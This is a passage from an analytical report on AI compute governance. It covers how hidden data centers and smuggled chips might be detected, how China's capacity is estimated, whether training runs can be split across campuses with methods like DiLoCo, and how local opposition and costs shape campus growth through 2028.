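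An undeclared site would have to stay secret during both construction and training. Training might not take long. At 35 percent utilization, 100,000 H100e could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days and one the size of Grok 4's in five and a half months. With 10,000 H100e, the smaller run would take about eleven months. Construction would add to that time. xAI got Colossus 1 running in an existing factory in less than half a year, while Huawei took 20 months from clearing the land at Horinger to opening the first building.

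The cumulative chance of discovery rises over that time. If the monthly chance were 5 percent, an illustrative figure, a site would have a 74 percent chance of staying secret for six months and a 29 percent chance of staying secret for two years.

Some proposed agreements would require governments to find much smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about 1/600 of the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Governments would have to find clusters that small mainly through chip records. The paper argues that even classified government projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

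### What outsiders know about China

China is the hardest test of these methods. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's Horinger and Wuhu campuses and Alibaba's Zhangbei campus total about 166,000 H100e. That is 15 percent of the compute Chinese customers had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what they have now. An earlier Epoch AI database covered only 10 to 20 percent of Chinese computing performance, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

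Secrecy explains some of the missing capacity. China stopped submitting systems to the public Top500 ranking of supercomputers in 2022, and US export controls give owners a reason to say little, especially if they use smuggled chips. But the missing capacity would also fit easily into ordinary buildings. China had 633 large data centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers in 2023 (Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). If the missing 950,000 H100e were divided equally among those 60 centers, each would have about 16,000, which would draw 33 megawatts at Horinger's efficiency.

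Known sites can also be misleading. Zhangbei looked like the largest of the three until Epoch AI cut its estimate. Globaia's copy of the data lists 213,211 Nvidia H20s there, with a combined peak speed of only about 32,000 H100e. Zhangbei has nearly twice as many chips as Horinger but well under half the computing capacity.

Epoch AI reported on 6 November 2026 that Horinger had 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. That percentage is consistent with the June estimate of Colossus 2's capacity, but using the estimate for the end of November gives 5.5 percent. An unconfirmed second phase could bring Horinger to as many as 50 buildings, according to one report that Epoch AI cites. If those buildings averaged as much compute as the three now operating, the campus would have about 1.35 million H100e, close to Colossus 2's present size.

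China has enough chips for a campus two or three times as large as Horinger, and Epoch AI could have missed one. A Chinese campus among the world's five largest is much less likely. It would need more than 769,000 H100e, about two-thirds of all Chinese capacity at the end of 2025. Even if that capacity kept growing at the pace of the previous two years, such a campus would need about a third of the national total in November 2026.

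Chip supply can also help check the report of a gigawatt site for Z.ai, the Chinese developer. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, a gigawatt would run about 660,000 Ascend chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei's reported production target for all of 2025 was 400,000. Unless Z.ai has a large supply of foreign chips, a gigawatt is more likely to be the project's final size than its current running capacity.

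Huawei's output should stay well below Nvidia's, partly because its memory supply is limited. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Imports could increase China's computing power faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also provide nearly three times the computing power Chinese customers had at the end of 2025.

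### Smuggled chips

According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, mostly slower models made to comply with the export rules, and smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of faster ones. Later reports suggest more smuggling. *5G CATS* (2026) cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. That would buy 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or about 29,000 at $35,000 each, the cost per chip of a complete server. A single cluster of 40,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 84 days.

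Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes one planned site with about 80,500 of the GPUs. The site would have the same computing capacity as Horinger, using chips that US export rules restricted when the plans became public. The companies appear to expect more of these chips, but they may never get them.

Court cases show how long smuggling can go on. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping GPUs to China through Singapore and Malaysia, and alleged that the shipments had begun almost three years earlier, in October 2022. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, for allegedly sending $300 million of servers the same way with false paperwork. Some of those servers contained gaming GPUs, which Epoch AI's sales figures leave out, so an analyst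 relying on those figures would not know that these chips were missing.

### Location checks built into chips

Investigators in these cases had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records. A chip that could prove its location would make this much easier. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometers away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as its secret key is safe. This method can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it can't identify a building. *5G CATS* proposes using 5G mobile networks to authorize chips.

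Nvidia had built its own location-verification technology by December 2025, according to a Reuters report listed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. In March 2026, a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

A smuggler can keep a chip offline, and the exporter would then know only that it had stopped responding. Repairs and network faults can also make a chip stop responding, so someone would have to investigate each case, starting with buyers who have lost contact with thousands of chips at once. The checks also could not locate Huawei's chips, or the millions of Nvidia chips already in use that lack the feature.

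## Testing whether one training run can be spread over several campuses

In May 2026, only five campuses had enough chips to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If a developer can split a run of that size between sites, many smaller campuses could host a share of it, and a list of the largest campuses would be a much poorer guide to where the next record run could happen. Whether splitting works depends mainly on how fast the sites can exchange results.

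### The limit on exchange time

The simplest way to split a run is to treat each site like one of the groups of chips on a single campus, with its own copy of the model and a share of each batch. The sites then have to average their changes after every batch before any of them can continue. This is efficient only if the exchange takes much less time than processing the batch. For sites connected in a ring:

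Synchronization time = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ link bandwidth + route length × 5 microseconds per kilometer

The first term is the time needed to send the data, and the second is the time light takes to travel through the fiber. Each site adds its own numbers to those it receives and passes on the sum, so each link carries about one full set of changes however many sites there are, and adding a site mainly increases the distance the data must travel.

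Splitting the model itself between sites is harder, because the chips then have to exchange intermediate results many times within a batch. *PowerScale* (2026) calls this "highly inefficient and brittle" over an ordinary long-distance network. Nvidia thinks one version, in which each site holds a block of consecutive layers, tolerates delay well enough to use between data centers.

### A 10-gigawatt example

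Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) applies the condition to a 10-gigawatt run lasting about 100 days. The article's summary mentions a dozen sites, but the calculation uses 23, each next to a gas power plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Two pairs of these plants are only about a kilometer apart, so the 23 sites would count as 21 campuses under the 10-kilometer rule of thumb. A 4,800-kilometer fiber ring connects the sites.

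The sites would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as many as Grok 4 took. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters that learns from 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes 1.8 million batches, and finishing them in 100 days leaves about 4.8 seconds for each. At two bytes per parameter, one set of changes is 144 terabytes. If each link carries 6 petabits, or 750 terabytes, a second:

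Synchronization time = 144 ÷ 750 + 4,800 × 0.000005 = 0.192 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

This is 4.5 percent of the time per batch, so the run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus. The delay would probably be shorter, because a site can start sending some changes while still computing others.

Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the network would add less than 0.2 percent to the cost of the buildings and server racks. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, including $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the server racks another $150 billion.

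The result is most sensitive to the batch size. Larger batches leave more time between exchanges, but beyond a certain size they hardly improve training. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from smaller experiments. That is about 17 times the largest batch that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. With DeepSeek's 63 million tokens, the sites would have only 0.27 seconds per batch, and exchanges of 0.22 seconds could lengthen the run by 80 percent.

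Simulations of slower networks give mixed results. According to *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), delays over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce how much communication overlaps with computation. A hundred kilometers adds only a millisecond to a round trip, so this should matter mainly if batches are very short or the software exchanges many messages one after another. *GeoTrain* (2026) tested two programs that decide how to divide a run among three simulated sites with links of about 10 gigabits a second. With delays of up to 10 milliseconds, both used two of the sites and left out the slowest. At 50 milliseconds, which corresponds to at least 5,000 kilometers of fiber, one program switched to a single site and the other still used two.

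### Exchanging less data, less often

Sites can manage with much slower links if they don't synchronize after every batch. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method:

1. All sites start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of batches, for example 100 or 500, using its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones to get its total change.
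4. The sites average these changes.
5. They apply the average to the starting copy, along with some of the momentum from earlier rounds, and begin again from the result.

In the original test, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and the model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way. But each time the groups communicated, they had to send updates for the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) solves this by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging updates for one fragment at a time while training continues. The groups apply each update slightly late, which has little effect on the model's performance.

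Developers can also compress the changes. *Streaming DiLoCo* uses 4 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16 or 32. Other methods send only the largest changes and store the rest to send later. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, synchronizing every 100 batches, sending the data in the background and using 4 bits would together reduce the required bandwidth from 6,000 terabits a second to about 0.6, less than the 0.8 that one channel of a modern fiber pair carries. But nobody has tested these methods on a model near that size.

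The savings also make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, two sites would need 14 percent more compute and 23 sites 84 percent more. For a company already spending $240 billion on buildings and servers, paying another $410 million for a dedicated fiber network and its switches is clearly better than accepting that penalty.

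In both versions of DiLoCo, a slow or broken site still holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes this wait. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the combined version. A site that fails can catch up when it returns. If a storm disabled one of eight equal campuses, the run would continue at seven-eighths of its speed.

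The Google team trained models of up to 9 billion parameters across eight separate groups of chips, and their benchmark scores matched those of ordinary training. This seems to conflict with a 1.5-fold penalty, though small models' scores are noisy and may hide some of the loss. The team also simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, with each chip failing once a year on average. In the simulation, its method spent 88 percent of the available time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can drop failed chips and continue. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), gives 27 percent for ordinary training because it uses a weaker baseline that has to stop for each failure.

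*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* takes another approach to the waiting problem by letting the copies of the model match only approximately. Its tests used models with up to about a billion parameters.

### Reinforcement learning at a distance

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several campuses, because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and the sites doing it don't need to exchange data with each other. One site trains the model and sends copies to the others, which use them to generate attempts and send these back as text. The training site updates the model using the highest-scoring attempts, then sends out new copies.

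No site has to wait if the other sites may use a slightly outdated model. According to Epoch AI, developers often allow a lag of two to five updates. The amounts of data are also manageable. Sending a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Returning a billion tokens of attempts, at about four bytes each, takes a third of a second.

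The startup Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on attempts from more than 800 nodes (separate computers or clusters). Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as learning from them. In a run with that ratio, an inspector at the training site would see only a fifth of the computing. The rest would look like ordinary inference at other sites, which makes such a run difficult to measure against a compute threshold.

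### What companies have done with linked campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests calling a run "distributed" if one company controls all the sites and "decentralised" if many contributors supply the computers. The distinction is useful because the two kinds differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more.

Google has reported splitting its largest training runs across data centers since 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra on groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers, with networks fast enough to synchronize the groups after every batch. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same approach for a later generation of models, with groups of 8,960 chips. The method is therefore well proven on frontier models, but the distances may have been short. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all on the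 New Albany campus. In 2024 SemiAnalysis forecast that Google would combine four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, one of them about 50 miles from the others, into a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. That forecast does not show that Google has trained one model on all four.

OpenAI may also have split a large run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists GPT-4.5 as a model that one company trained across many sites. If that is right, only part of the training took place at Microsoft's Goodyear campus, which Epoch AI treated as the training cluster.

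Nvidia has published the clearest measurement over a long distance. It trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs, first with all of them in Chicago, then with half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. Each data center combined its own GPUs' changes before sending them, and sent them in pieces while the GPUs continued computing. Utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent, so the two sites kept 96 percent of the single site's speed. However, Nvidia was testing its own software, and the GPUs had less than 1 percent of the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta. The round trip took 21 milliseconds, twice what the formula gives for 1,000 kilometers, presumably because fiber doesn't follow a straight line and equipment adds delay. Doubling the travel time in Epoch AI's example lengthens the exchange to 0.24 seconds, still only 5 percent of the time per batch.

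Microsoft makes the largest claims. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between its two Fairwater sites, which Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts about 700 miles apart. Microsoft says it has installed 120,000 miles of fiber for this network. It wants several sites to work on one job because, it says, no single location has enough land and power. At 700 miles, the fiber alone delays a round trip by only about 11 milliseconds. But Microsoft doesn't name a model it has trained across both sites or say how much efficiency it loses by splitting the work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also lets the company move different kinds of work between sites, so the connection alone doesn't prove that it has split a large training run.

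Google has also tested much slower connections. Douillard reports that the Decoupled DiLoCo team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than it could have with conventional synchronization. A large speedup is plausible because conventional synchronization sends a full set of changes after every batch, which would take about 38 seconds for this model at 5 gigabits a second.

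The Chinese claims are harder to assess. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post that relies on press reports, describes a research network that connects 40 cities and opened in December 2025. The network's director says that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on it takes about 16 seconds per step, and Chinese media report that the connected data centers reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single one. Distance is not a problem, since a 4,000-kilometer round trip adds only 20 milliseconds, but bandwidth could be. In another test, the network moved 72 terabytes in just under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits a second. At that speed, exchanging a full set of updates for a model with 200 billion parameters would take 32 seconds, twice the reported time per step. The 16-second figure therefore requires faster links than that test used, compressed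 updates or less frequent exchanges.

### Volunteers' scattered machines

Home connections are thousands of times slower than those between data centers. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary synchronization would take about 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Public projects therefore depend on methods like DiLoCo.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 is the best-documented case. Contributors trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, synchronizing every 100 batches and compressing the changes to 8 bits. They computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so communication took 16 percent of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as another from the same period trained with similar compute, which suggests that the method didn't reduce its quality much.

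These projects are still tiny. The largest that Epoch AI found by the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 800 to 8,000 times less than Grok 4. The most powerful active network, Templar, could perform 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second and would need three and a half years to reach the legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Prime Intellect trained its larger follow-up model, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster.

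The compute in decentralized training projects has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI thinks these projects' networks could grow by another factor of 30 to 3,000, based on past volunteer projects and the size of the Bitcoin network. It doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. Most of the computers would have to come from people and companies with no stake in the model, and a large developer can build something more efficient.

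### How many campuses one run could involve

The table divides a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP equally among several campuses. The second column adds 5 percent for full synchronization over dedicated fiber, and the third uses the extrapolated penalty for DiLoCo over slower links.

| Campuses | H100e at each, dedicated fiber | H100e at each, DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 372,000 | 372,000 |
| 2 | 195,000 | 213,000 |
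| 4 | 98,000 | 122,000 |
| 8 | 49,000 | 70,000 |
| 23 | 17,000 | 30,000 |

If the run were split across eight campuses linked by dedicated fiber, each would need about 41 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency. In May 2026, only five campuses could have handled the whole run alone, but at least 31 were large enough for an eighth of it. Each share would also be just below the proposed American reporting rule's threshold of 50,500 H100e under its 8-bit reading, so the rule would not apply unless it counted linked campuses as one cluster.

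A developer would still need all eight at once, and most would rather not split a run into so many parts. Epoch AI expects companies to spread a run mainly when it needs 10 gigawatts or more. One technical reason to avoid splitting a run is that a future training method may need so much more communication that only a single campus could run it well. Published long-distance tests used two sites with full synchronization and four with DiLoCo. A frontier run in late 2026 is therefore more likely to involve one to four campuses than twenty, except in reinforcement learning, where extra sites can join whenever they have spare chips.

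Spreading a training run over several campuses would increase the number of sites to watch much more than the number of companies. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears of losing track of compute are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own the data centers in question. A government could still question all of these companies, but it would have to ask which campuses are working on the same run as well as how many chips each campus has.

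## Judging whether politics, cost and demand will disperse the campuses

Developers can split a training run between campuses, but they have little reason to while they can still build bigger campuses. How long they can keep doing that depends on local politics, construction costs and what customers want the chips for.

The largest campus can grow while its share of the world's capacity shrinks. If it doubles in a year when world capacity triples, its share falls by a third. An analyst should therefore track three numbers separately:

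- the computing capacity of the largest site, which limits the run that one campus can carry
- the combined share of the five largest sites
- the number of sites above a fixed size, which shows how many places could host a given run

A useful fixed size is 372,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), enough to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

### Local opposition

In August 2026, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, according to a poll in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A year earlier, opinion had been roughly evenly split. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later.

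Trackers disagree about how many projects these groups have stopped, partly because they count different things. Data Center Watch includes delays, both in its *Q1 2026* (2026) and in the second-quarter figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed sustained opposition. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives a narrower count by the firm Relae, and CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026) gives one by RegLayer for October.

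| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Canceled | not given | about $130 billion |
| Heatmap | Year to early October | Canceled | not given | at least $260 billion |
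| RegLayer | October | Delayed, canceled or blocked | at least 47 | not given |

Adding the rows would count some projects twice, since a project delayed in March may be canceled in August. The trend is clearer than the total, with Relae's figure rising to 16 from seven a year earlier and Heatmap's third-quarter figure exceeding its total for all of 2025. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be an error for $271 billion.

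The dollar figures are hard to convert into computing capacity. A campus costs about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power with its chips but about $12 billion without them, and it isn't always clear whether an announced figure includes chips. Heatmap's $260 billion could therefore represent 7 to 21 gigawatts. Many of these projects might have failed anyway. Analysts at Bernstein consider only about 35 percent of planned American facilities realistic, according to CNews.

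Most of the blocked projects were much smaller than the leading campuses. Data Center Watch's first-quarter figures average $1.7 billion per project, equivalent to 45 to 140 megawatts. But opponents have also stopped very large projects. S&P Global reports that in July the developer QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre (8.5-square-kilometer) project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, which is more than twice the area of Stargate Abilene.

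Opposition can also affect sites before anyone proposes a project. On 14 July New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year. Fourteen other states considered bans or delays, though by July six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes local and state governments adopting restrictions before any developer has applied.

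These rules do not necessarily disperse computing. A ban on large sites favors small ones, but a developer that wants eight small sites needs eight approvals. By Heatmap's count, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled. At that rate, a developer would need to propose about 16 contested sites to get eight. Expanding an existing campus may be easier, because the owner already has land, power and a relationship with the county. A long moratorium on new sites could therefore increase the share of computing held by existing campuses.

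So far, opposition has not stopped the industry from growing. A market report by the property company CBRE, summarized in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, found a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, up 25 percent in a year. Tenants had already leased 80 percent of it. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring Despite Some Bumps* also reports rising construction starts.

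### Inference and renting from many suppliers

Distance from users rarely matters for inference, so developers can run most of it wherever they find power and permission, including at sites too small for a large training run. Voice assistants are a partial exception. If an assistant must reply within 300 milliseconds, moving its server from 2,500 to 100 kilometers away saves about 24 milliseconds on a round trip, or 8 percent of the limit.

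Demand for inference has grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent. A developer that is so short of chips takes capacity wherever it is available. But large campuses also run inference, as Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 shows, so growth in inference allows dispersal but does not require it.

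Developers are also spreading their work among more suppliers. In Epoch AI's June data, Anthropic uses six campuses, three belonging to Amazon, two to SpaceXAI and one to the cloud company Fluidstack. It also rents from Google and CoreWeave. OpenAI uses five operating campuses and is due to use seven more. Each developer now depends less on any one site, but renting from more suppliers doesn't disperse the world's chips. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, for example, the chips stayed in Memphis. In the longer run, though, tenants willing to use many sites make it easier for the owners of medium-sized ones to raise money.

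### National programs and security

Governments that want AI computing within their own borders would spread it across more countries. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project, puts Europe's share of world AI computing at about 5 percent. That would have been about 1.9 million H100e in November 2026, not much more than Colossus 2 alone. In the scenario, Europe triples its share by 2031, but most of the new capacity would open only in 2030 or 2031, even if governments had decided on this in 2026.

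National programs won't necessarily produce small sites, since a government with a limited budget may prefer one impressive campus. In 2025, the European Commission planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At 2.5 H100e per chip, each gigafactory would be a third the size of the world's fifth-largest campus in November 2026.

Some of the new foreign capacity will serve American companies. Epoch AI's June data show a campus in Sines, Portugal, growing from 32,000 H100e in April 2026 to 470,000 by September 2027, with Microsoft as the user. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI will use, was due to reach 2 million in January 2028.

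Since the Gulf strikes, the UAE has been planning to spread that project over several locations. The strikes may also push investment back to the United States, which would concentrate more capacity in one country. Index.vn's *AI trillion dollar investments face delays as infrastructure lags behind* says that tensions between the United States and Iran have stalled data center investment in the Middle East, but gives no figures.

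### Data centers in orbit

Data centers in orbit could avoid local opposition and get almost constant sunlight, but the technology is still experimental. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. The main engineering obstacle is heat, which a satellite has to radiate because space has no air or water to carry it away. A two-sided radiator panel at 45°C sheds about one kilowatt per square meter, before subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. Matching Abilene's 824 megawatts would therefore take about 0.8 square kilometers of radiator panels, as well as larger solar arrays and very fast links between satellites. Orbital computing is very unlikely to affect any of the three measures by 2028.

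### The advantages of an existing campus

Lower construction costs are only a modest reason to build giant campuses. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware that costs about the same wherever it is installed. If, for illustration, a giant campus saved a fifth of the remaining $14 billion, the total would fall by only 6 percent. Hardware that loses its value evenly over five years would lose $500 million a month, so leaving it idle for six months would cancel the saving. A site that gets power sooner can therefore easily be worth more than one that is cheaper to build.

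An owner that has already secured power can keep expanding at the same site. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta signed an agreement with Entergy for 7 gigawatts of power at its Hyperion campus. Epoch AI projects 1,632 megawatts of IT power there in 2028, or roughly 2 gigawatts for the whole facility. If Entergy delivers the full amount, Meta could more than triple the projected campus without finding more power elsewhere. Training at one site is also simpler because the chips don't need a long-distance network to work together.

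Abilene shows how existing sites attract new capacity. Epoch AI's June data include a separate "Crusoe Abilene Expansion", where Microsoft was due to have 1.5 million H100e by November 2027. Together with OpenAI's present campus, that makes about 2.5 million. Epoch AI may list them separately because the chips have different owners, but a tornado or a regional grid fault could affect both.

Rising borrowing costs could favor the largest companies. CNews, citing the Financial Times, reports that CoreWeave lost almost a quarter of its market value between 5 and 11 October 2026, and that two other data center companies postponed or suspended preparations to go public. Specialist cloud companies like CoreWeave own several of the medium-sized sites in Epoch AI's data, and would have trouble building more if investors withdrew. But the giant campuses need much more money. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's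 Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to cost over $100 billion.

### Forecasts to 2028 and their record

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI projected that Fairwater Wisconsin would become the largest tracked campus, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle would have 1,925 megawatts, Stargate New Mexico 1,750, Hyperion 1,632 and Colossus 2 1,531. Together the five would have 9.1 gigawatts, about twice what the five largest campuses had at the end of November.

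Earlier forecasts give some idea of how far to trust these dates.

| Campus | Earlier forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Complete in September 2027 | Complete in the second quarter of 2028 |
| Meta Prometheus | More than 1,360 MW by late 2026 | About 810 MW of facility power at the end of November 2026 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 H100e on 15 November 2026 | Not in the top five, so below 769,000 at the end of November |
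| Colossus 2 | 1.4 million H100e in 2026 | 1.475 million at the end of November |
| Meta Hyperion | First phase in January 2028 | Same date in June 2026 |

The Prometheus forecast is from GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) and probably refers to total facility power. Delays are common elsewhere too. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites satellite analysis that pointed to possible delays at 40 percent of sites, though the companies denied being behind schedule. An analyst should probably add six to nine months to a distant completion date, and less for a campus already running.

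The next table applies the three measures to the past and to the forecasts as published, without any allowance for delay.

| Date | Largest site (H100e) | Top-five share | Sites with at least 372,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 100,000 | about 7% | 0 |
| End of 2025 | 470,000 | about 10% | 1 |
| End of November 2026 | 1,475,000 | about 13% | at least 6 |
| April 2028 (forecast) | 3,700,000 | about 9% | 18 |

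The share for 2024 is the least certain of the past figures. The five largest sites on record at the end of that year had about 360,000 H100e. World capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so it was about 5.3 million H100e at the end of 2024, which puts the share at about 7 percent. Microsoft's Project Osmium first appears in the data in March 2025, with 150,000 H100e. If it was already that size in December 2024, the share was nearly 9 percent. The count for November 2026 would rise from six to eight if Amazon's campus in Madison County and DayOne's in Malaysia grew as Epoch AI expected in June.

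The 2028 row uses Epoch AI's June forecasts, except that Cedar Rapids is cut to the later figure of 2.3 million H100e. Hyperion, Cedar Rapids, Google's Goodnight campus in Texas, Stargate UAE and Colossus 2 would then have about 11.8 million H100e combined. If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 134 million, and these five campuses would have 9 percent of it. The largest site would be two and a half times its present size, and three times as many sites as now could host a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but the top five would have a smaller share of world capacity.

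The result is similar when measured in electrical power. The tracked sites' 15.7 gigawatts and 46 percent coverage imply about 34 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide in November 2026. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and capacity per megawatt grows 40 percent a year, power grows about 1.9-fold a year and reaches roughly 91 gigawatts by mid-2028. The five campuses' projected 9.1 gigawatts would be 10 percent of that.

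The forecast of a falling share depends mostly on how fast world capacity grows. The top five would keep a 13 percent share if world capacity grew only about 1.9-fold a year, and local opposition or tighter credit could slow growth that much. A campus that isn't in the forecasts yet could also raise the share. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt within 16 months of land clearing, so a site that breaks ground in early 2027 could be among the largest by mid-2028. If a campus missing from the forecasts reached 4 million H100e by April, the share would be about 10 percent. Delays at the leading campuses would lower the share, unless smaller sites fell behind by as much.

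The growth of the largest site is also likely to slow. Its IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would exceed 4 gigawatts by mid-2028, but the largest tracked project is only a little over half that size. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that the largest training run could use 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years if past growth continued. No single tracked campus is expected to be that large before Hyperion opens in January 2028, so a developer keeping to that schedule would have to link several campuses or treat the two Abilene sites as one.
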